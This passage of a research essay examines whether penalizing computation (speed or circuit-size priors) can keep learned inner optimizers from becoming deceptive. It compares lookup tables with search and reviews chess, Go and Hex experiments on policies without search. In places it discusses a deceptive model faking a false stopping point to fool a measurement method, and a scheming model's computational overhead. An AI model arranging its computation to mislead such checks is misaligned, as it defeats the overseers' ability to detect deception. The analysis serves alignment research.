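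A commenter suggested running the inner search separately to find M. An inner search has to try many candidates within the outer search's time limit, so its own limit on each candidate must be much shorter. Running it separately should therefore lead to M fairly quickly, even if the first few results were themselves searches. Christiano similarly hopes that the outer optimizer can eventually learn directly whatever an inner one would have learned. To do so, it would have to represent a hypothesis such as "some program passes this test within this time", and then search for that program itself. The designers could then apply their own penalty to M, since no inner search would remain. Christiano expects to have to do this but gives no method.

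### Attempts to forward a speed prior

Lucassen spent the summer of 2022 looking for a preference that would reproduce itself inside an inner learner, and reported that "roughly none of it worked". There was some reason to expect a solution, because a mixture of preferences for speed and simplicity might be stable if each leads to the other. Fast searches tend to find simple programs. Simple searches also tend to find fast programs, because the simplest way to test many programs is to run them all side by side, and those that finish early come up first. Running them one after another is less simple because it requires knowing which ones never stop.

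His first attempt assumed that every inner search works by dovetailing, which means repeatedly adding a new program to a list and running each program on the list a little further. A dovetailing search picks the program with the lowest value of

a × running time + b × exp(program length)

where the designers can adjust the ratio of a to b. The aim was to find a ratio for which the best-scoring dovetailing search would use the same ratio. But the search has to store its ratio, and the space this takes varies erratically. The ratio 1/2 takes about one bit, while 50/101, which is almost the same number and would select almost the same programs, takes about 12. A small change in the outer preference can therefore cause a large jump in the inner one. Lucassen found the same problem when he looked for a general proof that a fixed point exists. Choosing the single best search is a discontinuous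 operation, and he expected this to make such a proof very hard.

The second attempt did appear to make progress. Lucassen proposed restricting programs to tree-shaped circuits, in which each gate sends its output to at most one place. Separate tasks then can't share components, so the circuit for a family of tasks has to contain a separate subcircuit for each one. If any subcircuit were larger than necessary, the whole circuit would be too. The smallest tree therefore consists of the smallest trees for all the tasks, which is the property that ordinary circuits lack in Hubinger's proof. Lucassen only sketched this argument and said he didn't know how to prove it formally.

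The restriction makes such circuits extremely inefficient. If ten later calculations use the result of a 100-gate calculation, the tree must contain ten copies of those 100 gates. Even a circuit that adds two one-bit numbers normally uses the same signal twice. Since every additional hypothesis makes the tree larger, the penalty would also favor something close to a lookup table, and Lucassen suspected that it would prevent generalization almost entirely. The proposal removes the inner learner's advantage by forbidding reuse, which is what makes learning worthwhile.

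His third proposal was to give the model a tool that runs a candidate program on a training set the designers choose and returns its average loss. The penalty would count only a fraction of the computation done inside the tool. Running the final program would then make up a larger share of the total, so the penalty would favor fast programs more strongly. However, a model might reduce its penalty by running other computations through the tool as if they were candidate programs. For natural problems, the designers may also not know which training sets an inner learner would need.

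Another obstacle is that, with the values used above, generating candidates would still take 10,000 steps and running the winner 100, even if using the tool added no steps. The penalty would then mainly favor programs that are quick to generate, which are again likely to be simple.

Lucassen also considered making the search explicit. A model would produce either an answer or a learning algorithm, with a second output indicating which. If it produced an algorithm, the designers would run it and repeat the process until they reached an answer, then penalize only the final program, as intended. But if the model receives the original problem when it writes the next algorithm, it can solve the problem without penalty and output a program that just prints the answer, which takes almost no time to run. If it receives nothing about the problem, it can't tailor the algorithm to it. Penalizing the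 earlier stages as well would prevent unlimited computation there, but those stages might then consider only slow programs, leaving no fast one to choose.

The 2022 review of the speed-prior literature proposed measuring the final program instead of changing the learner's preferences. During training, designers would pause the model and train a copy of it to give the best answer it had found just before running its last candidate. The original's extra running time would be the time taken by that candidate, which the designers could penalize. The review suggests locating the stopping point by training a series of copies under different time limits. This multiplies the work of training, and a copy trained with a different loss may not follow the same search. A deceptive model might also arrange its computation so that the method found a false stopping point.

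The review also warns that a perfect solution may not be achievable. Results in complexity theory show that an efficient way of finding minimal circuits would make private-key cryptography impossible, so training is likely to find programs that are only close to the fastest. Whether that is good enough depends on how much slower the fastest deceptive program is. The estimates discussed earlier put a scheming model's extra computation at a fraction of a percent.

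### Whether gradient descent would penalize the inner learner anyway

Carauleanu suggested in 2021 that an ordinary penalty might be enough, although all these proposals assume it won't be. Gradient descent can change every part of the inner learner, and a loss that penalizes running time also penalizes the time the learner spends on the policies it tries. Training might therefore constrain both the learner and those policies. Carauleanu described no experiment to test this.

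Under Lucassen's formula, a penalty on total time strongly pushes gradient descent toward a learner that considers fast programs. If the learner considered only programs that run in 50 steps instead of 100, it would save 50,000 steps in the search and another 50 at the end. But the pressure applies to the candidates as a group. If one takes 150 steps while the rest take 100, it adds 50 steps when the learner tests it and another 50 if it wins. That is less than a tenth of a percent of the total, so the penalty would hardly discourage the learner from choosing it. The programs would be faster on average, but the penalty would offer little protection against a single slow and harmful one, which Lucassen noted could be enough to cause an unrecoverable error.

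A penalty on worst-case computation, such as a limit on circuit depth, doesn't help either, because it leaves spare computation on easier tasks, as it did with deceptive planning.

An inner learner can also keep learning after its weights are frozen, as the work on meta-reinforcement learning describes. Gradient descent can penalize the policies that the learner picks during training, but once training ends, nothing penalizes a policy that it picks for a new task. Carauleanu's suggestion therefore depends on training having built a preference for speed into the learner, and on that preference generalizing to tasks outside the training set.

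### How far delegation could go

Shavit doesn't fully accept Hubinger's proof, and *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* gives reasons to doubt that delegation could continue through many levels. If each optimizer could find a faster one, the penalty for rediscovering a fact would keep falling relative to the penalty for storing it, and the case for honest programs that store the training objective would weaken. Shavit asks why an optimizer several levels down could discover a strategy that the outermost one couldn't have found with a little more effort. An intermediate optimizer would also have to recognize, within a single training episode, that the one below it was better, and then abandon its own search. Shavit would have expected to see such chains in nature or in human development, but can't think of any.

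These are reasonable objections to an endless chain, but Hubinger's argument needs only one inner level, and the experiments with recurrent networks show that one level can arise, at least where the training problems call for it. Shavit adds that if delegation stops after a few levels, the innermost optimizer will have some fixed rate for trading time against length. That would limit how small the penalty on rediscovery could become, but the rate might still be far lower than the one the designers chose.

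Christiano found Hubinger's argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his original question, but he didn't think it should deter researchers from penalizing computation. Suppose designers find a competitive and safe way to search for models, perhaps by heavily penalizing computation in one part of the model. A model found this way might still run an unsafe search for a predictor X and report X's forecast. A person judging the forecast would have only indirect evidence for it, mainly that X had performed well on some data. The model could instead have used the safe method to find another predictor, X*. If the judge understood why the safe method is better, they would trust X* more wherever it disagreed with X, and training on their ratings would encourage the model to search safely.

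This proposal relies on the judge's ratings for the forwarding, so the judge has to know which kind of search produced each forecast. Lucassen found an inner search difficult to measure because the programs it considers are never written down, and a judge would face the same difficulty unless the model reported its methods honestly. Christiano called it "totally unclear" whether an approach based on speed could be applied recursively in this way.

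## Whether the cheapest program searches or remembers

Hubinger's proof assumes that the smallest circuit for a varied set of tasks computes its answers at run time, while Demski expected minimal circuits to store answers rather than search for them. Who is right depends on the task and what the penalty counts.

### Counting gates

A task with 20-bit inputs and 10-bit answers has 2^20, or about a million, possible inputs, so a complete table of answers holds about 10.5 million bits. A searching circuit tests candidate plans on each input and outputs the best one. If testing a plan takes 1,000 gates, a circuit that tests 2^10 plans needs about a million gates, and one that tests 2^20 plans needs about a billion. If the table takes one gate per stored bit, the smaller search would need about a tenth as many gates as the table, and the larger search about a hundred times as many.

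A well-designed circuit can hold the table in far fewer gates than that, using a method explained in the lecture notes *DeMorgan Circuits and Formulas* (Rossman and Li, 2019). The circuit splits the table in half according to one bit of the input and uses three gates to choose between the halves. Doing this for 16 of the 20 input bits leaves 65,536 small tables for each bit of the answer, each with 16 one-bit entries. Only 2^16 = 65,536 different tables of that size exist, so the circuit can build each of them once and use it for all ten answer bits. The choosing takes about 2 million gates and the small tables about 200,000.

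*Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions* (Frandsen and Miltersen, 2005) analyzes a tighter construction that reduces the total to roughly 1.4 million gates. The paper's counting argument, applied to the same example, implies that most such tables need at least about 400,000 gates. The million-gate search is therefore about as large as a well-built table, while the billion-gate search is still more than 700 times larger. These figures assume that the answers follow no pattern. A million-gate search's answers must follow one, because the search circuit generates them all, so the smallest circuit for the task may be smaller than both the search and the table.

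Reusing parts also requires that the table never change. If the circuit reads its answers from rewritable memory, those answers can't be built into the circuit in advance. *On Tightening The Bounds of Multiplexer* (2025) proves that looking up one of N rewritable bits takes at least 2N + log N gates, and the best known design needs only slightly more than 2N. With that design, the table in the example would take about 21 million gates, and the smaller search would clearly be the better choice.

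### Demski's rule of thumb

In a 2020 discussion with Demski, Kosoy pointed out that a circuit of about t² gates can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine, so a circuit can run a search without memorizing its results. Demski derived from this the rule of thumb that a minimal circuit should run any search that is faster than exponential and memorize the results of any that is slower. This is because a table of results grows exponentially with the length of the input, so the table and the search circuit are comparable in size when the search also takes exponential time.

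The t² bound is correct, but it comes from the simplest construction. Rossman and Li also give a bound of order t log t, from 1979, and say that nobody knows whether a better one is possible. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) still relies on the t log t bound. Ignoring constant factors, 1.4 million gates are enough to reproduce about 1,200 steps of search under the first bound and about 85,000 under the second. Both bounds are upper limits on the size of the searching circuit. They can show that a search is smaller than a table, but they can't show the reverse, because a particular search may have a much smaller circuit than the general method produces.

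The rule is also too coarse to settle individual cases. For inputs of n bits, a search over 2^(n/2) plans and a search over 2^n plans both take exponential time. In the example, where n = 20, the first is about the same size as the table and the second is hundreds of times larger. It is more useful to compare the number of gates the search needs with 2^n × m / n, where m is the number of bits in each answer. Here that is about 520,000 gates.

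### Other penalties, other answers

The ranking changes if the penalty is on depth. Each split of the table adds two layers of gates, so a table for 20-bit inputs is about 40 layers deep. If testing a plan takes 30 layers and each round of pairwise elimination takes four, a parallel search is 70 layers deep with 2^10 plans and 110 with 2^20. The table is shallower than both searches, but comparing about a thousand times as many plans adds only 40 layers, so a penalty on depth does little to limit how many plans a network compares.

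A lookup table isn't always the shallowest circuit. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* gave the example of checking whether a number is odd, which takes only one bit of the input, while a table's depth grows with the input's length. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks are unlikely to be that easy.

Tables do best when the penalty counts only the operations a program performs, not its storage. Christiano explained that a circuit can't memorize a big table and then use only the part it needs, because all of its gates count toward the penalty. He agreed that on a machine that can do this, a table is always faster than a learner. In the example, the lookup takes at least 30 operations to read the input and write the answer, while the two searches take about a million and a billion.

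Real machines also need time to move signals. The commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior* proposed a penalty that includes the length of the wires. The storage a signal can reach grows at most with the cube of the time available, so finding an entry in a table of N bits takes time at least proportional to the cube root of N. For 10.5 million bits that is about 220 units, where one unit is the time a signal takes to cross one stored bit. A billion-gate parallel search would also be spread out, and a signal would take about 1,000 units to cross it. Hubinger thought the proposal was basically a penalty on circuit size, and these figures rank the programs in much the same way as circuit size does.

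Levin's measure, which adds program length to the logarithm of running time, reverses the result. If the search program is 10,000 bits long, even a billion operations add only 30 bits, while the table has to include 10.5 million bits of answers. In the earlier example of a single maze, the stored route scored one bit better under Levin's measure, but there the program had to store only one answer.

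| Measure | Lookup table | Search over 2^10 plans | Search over 2^20 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size, gates | 0.4 to 1.4 million | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| Circuit depth, layers | about 40 | about 70 | about 110 |
| Operations per input, storage free | about 30 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| Levin's measure, bits | about 10.5 million | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |

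The next table lists the routes that optimization could take, classified by the same reasoning. A route is "closed" if the penalty is larger for it than for some alternative that does equally well, and "open" otherwise.

| Penalty on | Serial search | Parallel search | Memorization | Inner learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | closed if plans far outnumber inputs | closed if plans far outnumber inputs | closed if inputs far outnumber plans | open if tasks are varied |
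| Circuit depth | closed | mostly open | open | open if it tests policies in parallel |
| Operations, storage free | closed | closed | open | closed for tasks a table can cover |
| Length plus log of time | open | open | closed unless inputs are few | open |

None of these penalties blocks every route. The penalty that most discourages search does not penalize memorization, and penalties that discourage memorization tend to still allow an inner learner.

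### Shah and Hubinger on hardcoding the answer

Shah objected to the first assumption of *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* by asking why the fastest program would learn a policy when it could already contain it. People train image classifiers because they don't know how to write them directly. If they did, the program they wrote would be faster. Shah reasoned that if selecting for speed removes deception, it should also remove search and leave only the search's correct output.

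A lookup table is the extreme case of remembering instead of searching. It can be quite small in a deterministic environment, because it has to store only the actions along the best path. It may have to be exponentially larger in a random environment, but Shah suggested that a program could then use something like a table built from higher-level abstractions. If there are several tasks, nested conditions could identify the current one and run the best policy for it.

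Hubinger replied that the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the fastest program. A table needs gates for every entry, so it could be larger than a learner even where it is faster. He expects the smallest circuit to be a table at first, but a learner can reuse roughly the same computation for each new problem, while the table keeps growing. If a learner takes 10 million gates and each unrelated task adds 1.4 million gates to the table, the learner becomes smaller at the eighth task.

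Shah initially answered that running time and circuit size coincide, since a machine that simulates a circuit one gate at a time takes time proportional to the number of gates. He later withdrew this, conceding that a speed prior that matches circuit size isn't typical. The difference matters for the nested conditions because an ordinary computer runs only one of a program's 1,000 stored policies, while a circuit contains the gates for all 1,000.

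Hubinger also thought some sets of tasks were too large for a table even if only speed counted. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function. There are infinitely many such functions, and he would be surprised if something like gradient descent weren't the fastest method. Even for a large finite set, finding the right entry in the table could take a long time.

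Shah accepted that a table can't handle infinitely many inputs, but still expected the fastest program to combine very good heuristics that solve the problem directly. He saw learning as what a program does when nobody knows enough to write those heuristics down. Quadratics, the simplest convex functions, suggest that both views could be right, depending on the number of variables. Solving directly for the lowest point of a quadratic with n variables takes about n³/3 multiplications, while one step of gradient descent takes about n². Descent is therefore faster if it gets close enough within n/3 steps. That limit is three steps for ten variables, so the direct method will usually be faster, but it rises to more than 300,000 steps for a million variables, where descent will usually be faster.

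### Programs that do both

Penalizing length limits pure memorization. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* calculates the shortest possible table for a given number of tested inputs. For 1,000 inputs, with all inputs and outputs different, the table has to distinguish 2,000 strings at about 11 bits each, or 22,000 bits in total. A shorter program that passes all 1,000 tests must compute at least part of the answer, though not necessarily by searching. A commenter added that almost all real programs mix algorithms with lookup, so the more useful question is usually which algorithm a program contains.

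Gwern's chess-endgame program is a mixture of this kind, storing the results of common endgames and calculating the rest. This helps because some inputs are much more common than others. In the earlier example, suppose that 1 percent of the inputs make up 90 percent of the cases. Storing those inputs and their answers takes about 315,000 bits and reduces the average work of the smaller search from a million operations to about 100,000. Extending the table to every input would take about 10 million more bits to save the remaining 100,000 operations. A penalty on both storage and average time will therefore often be lowest for a program that stores some answers and searches for the rest.

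In a plain circuit, the same mixture of search and table has no advantage, because the gates for the search count toward the circuit's size even when the answer is in the table. A penalty on circuit size therefore discourages such caching, while a penalty on average time encourages it. Gwern also noted that the method works for many board games, so a system trained on a variety of them should learn the general template and adapt it to each one, which would make it an inner learner with a cache.

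Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University measured the best mixture of computation and lookup for language models in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026). Ordinary language models have no built-in way to look things up, so they use several early layers to reconstruct fixed facts, such as the meaning of a name that spans several tokens. The researchers added a table called Engram, which uses the last few tokens as an address and retrieves the same small number of entries however large the table gets.

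Cheng and colleagues held the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant, and varied how they divided the parameters that sit idle for any given token. Some went to Engram's table and the rest to "experts", subnetworks of which only a few run at a time. The models performed best when the table got 20 to 25 percent of these parameters. In models with about 10 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table about 60 percent produced roughly the same loss as having no table, and larger shares made the models worse. They concluded that "memory cannot replace computation in this regime".

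The table also improved reasoning more than knowledge. A model with 27 billion parameters and Engram scored 3.4 points higher than an equally large model without it on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The researchers found that the early layers no longer had to reconstruct fixed facts, which effectively made the network deeper. Under a fixed limit on computation, memory that takes less computation can therefore leave more for elaborate processing elsewhere, which could include search. The experiment didn't penalize computation, so it can't show whether a model would give up search if searching raised its loss.

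### When trained networks stop memorizing

Experiments with small networks support Hubinger's expectation that learning overtakes memorization as the number of tasks grows. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) studies transformers that must infer a task from examples in their input and compares them with two idealized predictors. The memorizing predictor is limited to the training tasks and almost always fits the training data better. The generalizing predictor is simpler and also works on new tasks.

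With a small or moderate number of training tasks, a network that has begun to generalize may later switch to memorizing, because the better fit eventually outweighs the added complexity. With many tasks, memorizing becomes so complex that the switch takes far longer. Widening some layers made memorization more common, as one would expect if width makes storage easier. Similarly, in *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the loss on new tasks rose during training when there were few training prompts and fell steadily when there were many.

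*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) offers an explanation based on weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A circuit that memorizes must store each new training example, so it becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, while a circuit that generalizes can stay the same. Memorizing is more efficient for very small datasets, and the two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size. This crossover resembles the one between tables and learners, but because the penalty is on weights, it gives little guidance about a penalty on running time, under which a larger table needn't be slower. A network can also generalize without search, by using a fixed formula.

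### What speed leaves out

The program that needs the least computation on the training data may do poorly on other data. In Hubinger's simulation of bouncing balls, a program that checks only neighboring balls for collisions fails once the balls mix. With 100 balls, checking every pair takes 4,950 comparisons at each time step, while checking six neighbors for each ball takes at most 600. A preference for short programs would favor checking every pair, because restricting the check to neighbors takes extra instructions. Hubinger thinks a penalty on circuit size would do somewhat better than a penalty on time alone, since the resulting program should at least handle collisions at new positions within a neighborhood.

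A speed prior also favors unrolling loops. A general program for following a path repeats one instruction and checks after each step whether it has arrived. If no training maze has more than ten forks, a program can save time by using ten copies of the instruction and no checks, but it will stop too early in a maze with eleven forks.

Many networks have to unroll their loops even without a penalty. A commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* pointed out that a basic feed-forward network uses each weight only once per input, so training has to build every repetition of a loop separately. The commenter took this as a reason to doubt that training will produce iterative search in such networks. A transformer applies the same weights to many tokens, but within one pass it does so in parallel and can't feed one result into the next repetition. Neither the commenter's argument nor Vendrov's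 similar one about transformers applies to recurrent networks or reasoning models.

How much worse a speed prior generalizes may also depend on what the program has to predict. The basic equations of particle physics fit on a page but take enormous computation to simulate, and Hubinger sees no evidence that the physical world follows the faster approximations physicists use. Preferring short programs should therefore give much better predictions of fundamental physics than preferring fast ones. But evolution selected brains partly for using little energy, which usually means using little computation, so preferring fast programs might work well for predicting people.

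### Size, width and double descent

The objection to Hubinger's argument from double descent was that the experiments varied a network's width, not its speed. Doubling the width of every layer roughly quadruples the number of multiplications but adds no sequential steps. The objection is therefore sound if the penalty is on depth or elapsed time, but not if it is on circuit size or total operations, which both grow with width.

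In double descent, among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the larger ones do better on new data. In *Inductive biases stick around*, Hubinger inferred that these larger networks had found simpler solutions, despite having more parameters. He regards mesa-optimizers as simple, compressed policies, so he expects the pressure toward them to persist as networks grow. If he is right, a penalty on size might discourage learned search, but it would do so by making the network worse at finding simple solutions of any kind.

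One commenter replied that a "simple" function can mean one that is smooth or one that has a short description, and that neither implies the other. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but isn't smooth. If gradient descent favors smooth functions, larger networks could generalize better without being any more likely to contain a search.

Another commenter noted that double descent appears only when training continues long after performance on held-out data has stopped improving. Developers normally stop earlier, in which case performance improves steadily with size. That removes the sharp drop that Hubinger's argument against speed priors relied on, but a penalty on size would still reduce performance, because a smaller network would perform worse than a larger one.

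## How much ability survives without run-time search

Board games offer a direct way to measure what a program loses when it relies on stored skill instead of searching. In programs such as AlphaZero, researchers can switch off the tree search and let the network choose moves alone. They compare the results on the Elo scale, where a lead of d points gives the stronger player an expected score of

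1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 200 points is therefore worth about 76 percent of the points, and a lead of 400 about 91 percent. The scale has no natural zero, so it can't show that a network keeps a certain percentage of its ability. Ratings also depend on the pool of opponents, which makes it risky to subtract one pool's ratings from another's.

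### Switching off the search

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared the strength of AlphaGo Zero with and without run-time search. AlphaGo Zero learned Go only by playing itself. Its training worked much like Expert Iteration, with the network learning to predict which moves its own tree search would favor. After 40 days and 29 million games, the full program reached a rating of 5,185 with five seconds per move, while the network alone reached 3,055. If the Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Yet the network rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which had used tree search to beat the European champion in 2015.

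Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, tested a small chess network with several amounts of search. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics processors and used about 100 billion search simulations, each of which follows a line of play and evaluates the position it reaches.

| Searches per move | Rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
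| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The first 100 searches add about as much strength as the next 99,900. A penalty that allowed 100 searches per move but not 100,000 would therefore preserve about half of the strength gained from search.

The table also shows that the network only partly learned to match the searches it was trained on, which grew from 300 to 800 visits per move. If it matched them fully, it would play better without search than it does with 100 visits per move, but it plays 798 points worse.

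### How much training replaces a search

Perhaps more training could close such a gap. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much training that takes in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks, ranging from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, then had some of the 9×9 snapshots play with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes.

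Each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a fifteenfold reduction in run-time computation at the same playing strength, until the search tree had only one node. At this rate, reducing run-time computation by a factor of 512 takes about 200 times as much training computation, since 15^2.3 is roughly 512 and 10^2.3 is roughly 200.

The clearest support for the displacement view is that playing strength stays the same when the computation moves into training. A penalty on run-time computation would favor this shift if the base optimizer had enough training compute.

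Jones had expected run-time computation to be much "cheaper" than training computation and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's eventual explanation is that a search has to optimize for only one position, while training has to optimize for the whole distribution. The toy model of tuning and search makes the same assumption when it divides the tuning among N instances.

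Additional training may replace less search on harder problems. On a 9×9 board, the best networks with a 64-node search match perfect play after less than three hours of training on one graphics processor. But the minimum training computation for perfect play grows sevenfold with each added row and column, so an 11×11 board would need about 49 times as much. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found a similar relationship between training computation and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. That supports extending Jones's finding about training to other games, but not the rate at which training replaces search.

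### Chess without a tree search

Chess is too large to solve, so a distilled policy can be compared only with its teacher. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to label about 530 million positions from 10 million online games. The engine spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move, producing 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on 128 of Google's TPU chips to predict these estimates.

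The transformer was rated 2,299 in a tournament where its teacher, Stockfish, was rated 2,711. With that gap, it would score about 9 percent against Stockfish. The loss looks smaller on a set of 10,000 puzzles, where the transformer solved 95.4 percent and Stockfish solved 99.8 percent, although the transformer failed on 23 times as many. Memorization can't explain the puzzle result, because only 1.33 percent of the positions were in the training data.

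A single copy of Stockfish would have needed 8,864 days to produce the labels. In the same time it could have chosen about 530 million moves itself, so distillation saves computation overall only if the transformer plays more moves than that.

The transformer also does a little run-time search. It scores every legal move, typically about 30, and plays the one with the highest score. This comparison looks only one move ahead and can supply about five bits of selection. A policy in the stricter sense names a move directly. Ruoss and colleagues also tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on it, in three ways: scoring each legal move, naming a move directly, and searching with 400 simulations.

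In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) later trained a network whose design follows the geometry of the board, using games in which Leela had searched 600 nodes per move. They set their rating scale by fixing the earlier transformer at its published rating of 2,299.

| Network | Names a move directly | Compares all legal moves | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
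| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | – | 2,299 | 2,711 (its teacher) |
| Chessformer | 2,374 | 2,466 | – |

Removing the tree search lowers AlphaZero's rating by 478 points if the network can still compare legal moves, and by 693 if it can't. Leela's rating falls by 440 and 566 points in the same two cases. Most of the loss in both programs therefore comes from removing the deeper search.

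What a policy learns from also affects how much ability it keeps without search. When Ruoss and colleagues trained small transformers on equal amounts of data, the one that copied Stockfish's best move was about 250 points weaker than the one that estimated the value of each move. They suspected that the best move alone gives a network too little information about the alternatives. Chessformer's results fit this explanation. Its policy learned from the search's full distribution of preferences over moves, and it is only 92 points weaker than the Chessformer version that compares all legal moves. It also rates 75 points above the earlier transformer while using about one fifty-sixth of the computation per move.

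Newer search-free models are even stronger. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess models that follow written instructions about style, lists ratings of 2,230 to 2,580 against Stockfish for the best of these search-free models, and 2,354 for QUEEN, a language model that reasons before it moves. Single-pass networks can therefore play as well as this reasoning model. But their training differs, so the comparison doesn't show how well QUEEN would play if it had to move without reasoning first.

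Better policies haven't made search unnecessary, and the leading chess engines all still use it. Putting Chessformer inside the full Leela engine raised the engine's rating by more than 100 points, so the improved policy also strengthened the search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports Computer Chess Rating Lists ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela in April 2026, though these come from a different rating pool.

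### Where the stored policy fails

Chess masters who reviewed the transformer's games for Ruoss and colleagues found that it usually lost to other programs because of a single tactical blunder. The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. It has no memory of its earlier moves, so when several moves seemed certain to win, it could switch between plans from one turn to the next. For online games, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them had a predicted winning chance above 99 percent, so the online ratings include a little help from search.

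*Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) tested Chessformer's direct policy on positions where the player to move can force checkmate. A position counted as solved only if the network chose a correct move at every step.

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions solved, percent | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |

A correct first move in a mate-in-five leaves a mate-in-four. If the shorter puzzles are typical of the positions that follow, the network finds the first move of a mate-in-five about 75 percent of the time (58.0/77.2), compared with 99 percent for a mate-in-two. So scores fall on longer puzzles partly because the first move is harder to find when the mate is further away, and not only because there are more chances to make a mistake.

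The positions come from a public collection of puzzles taken from online games. So even on fairly familiar inputs, the network retains only part of the ability when the right answer depends on a long calculation. But in 71 percent of its puzzle failures, the correct move was its second choice. A search that examined only the top two moves could correct most of these failures if it could recognize the better one. A penalty strong enough to eliminate large searches might still allow this small one.

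Imitation could cause part of the gap. Miłosz and colleagues point out that a search's preferences are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who can't search on the next turn. The training games also come from a stronger player, so they contain different positions from those the policy reaches by itself. To remove both problems, they trained the network further through self-play without search, rewarding good results. After 2,000 training steps, accuracy on mates in four rose from 77 to about 81 percent, but the largest gain in rating was only about 17 points. These problems therefore seem to explain little of the gap of several hundred points, although a longer run might have gained more.

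A version trained on puzzles alone solved 96.8 percent of a set on which the original solved 93.9 percent, but its rating was 258 points lower than the original's. This is a reason not to treat the transformer's 95.4 percent on puzzles as a measure of how much of Stockfish's ability it retained.

As with Expert Iteration, all these chess networks had a search to copy, so they show how much of the search's ability a policy can hold, but not what a penalty on computation would produce. The self-play runs rewarded good play without search, but they too started from a network that had learned from a search. Even when a network chooses a move directly, it may do some look-ahead internally. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines this possibility.

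### Unfamiliar positions

A stored policy should fall further behind a search in positions unlike those it learned from. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's best move. They first removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn has been promoted, such as those with three white queens, so such positions could appear only in tests.

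The network did slightly worse on unfamiliar puzzles, solving 54.7 percent of them compared with 58.8 percent of familiar ones. It did much worse on artificial boards with as many as 15 knights, where its knowledge of the rules carried over much better than its ability to choose a good move. On these boards, 90 percent of its moves were legal, but only 2 percent matched Stockfish's first choice.

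Full games in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row, gave a clearer comparison with search. The network played five weakened versions of Stockfish in both standard chess and Chess960. Its rating relative to each version was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960. Against the middle version, its expected score fell from about two thirds of the points to one third. In Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, the network finished last against five versions of an engine built for chess variants, though it won 107 of 500 games.

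By contrast, on the public chess site Lichess, where the network played both people and programs, it was rated 1,550 in standard chess and 1,571 in Chess960. It ranked above 48.5 and 42.9 percent of players respectively. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns and memorized openings, so the shuffled pieces handicap them too, while Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

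Ruoss and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Playing mostly against programs, their small transformer (9 million parameters) earned a Lichess rating of 2,054 in standard chess but only 1,539 in Chess960. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different models and opponents.

These tests partly support both views. The small loss on unusual puzzles fits the displacement view, since much of the stored skill carries over. The loss against Stockfish in Chess960 supports the view that total optimization falls, because the search adapts to the new starting positions better than the policy does. But a drop of 240 points weakens the policy without disabling it. If such a policy pursued a harmful goal in unfamiliar conditions, its disadvantage would probably depend on whether its opponents could search or had to rely on their own experience.

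### Policies and planners in control tasks

The advantage of search also depends on how well the searching program evaluates unfamiliar options. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that learn a model of how their actions change the world. At each step, a planner uses the model to simulate sequences of three actions. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards and a learned value function's estimate of the rewards after that, then carries out the first action of a high-scoring sequence.

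Chang and colleagues compared two similar learning methods on 17 tasks. TD-MPC2 normally uses a planner, and it did better with the planner than without it on 12 of the tasks. MR.Q normally acts from a learned policy, and adding the same planner made it worse on 16. The two methods' world models were about equally accurate, so a less accurate model doesn't explain the difference.

The planner failed mainly because it selected actions whose value the program had overestimated. The value function learns from the actions that the policy would take, so its estimates for other actions are less reliable. A planner looks for high estimates, so it is likely to find ones that are too high. Search can therefore also do badly on unfamiliar inputs, even with an accurate model of what its actions will do next.

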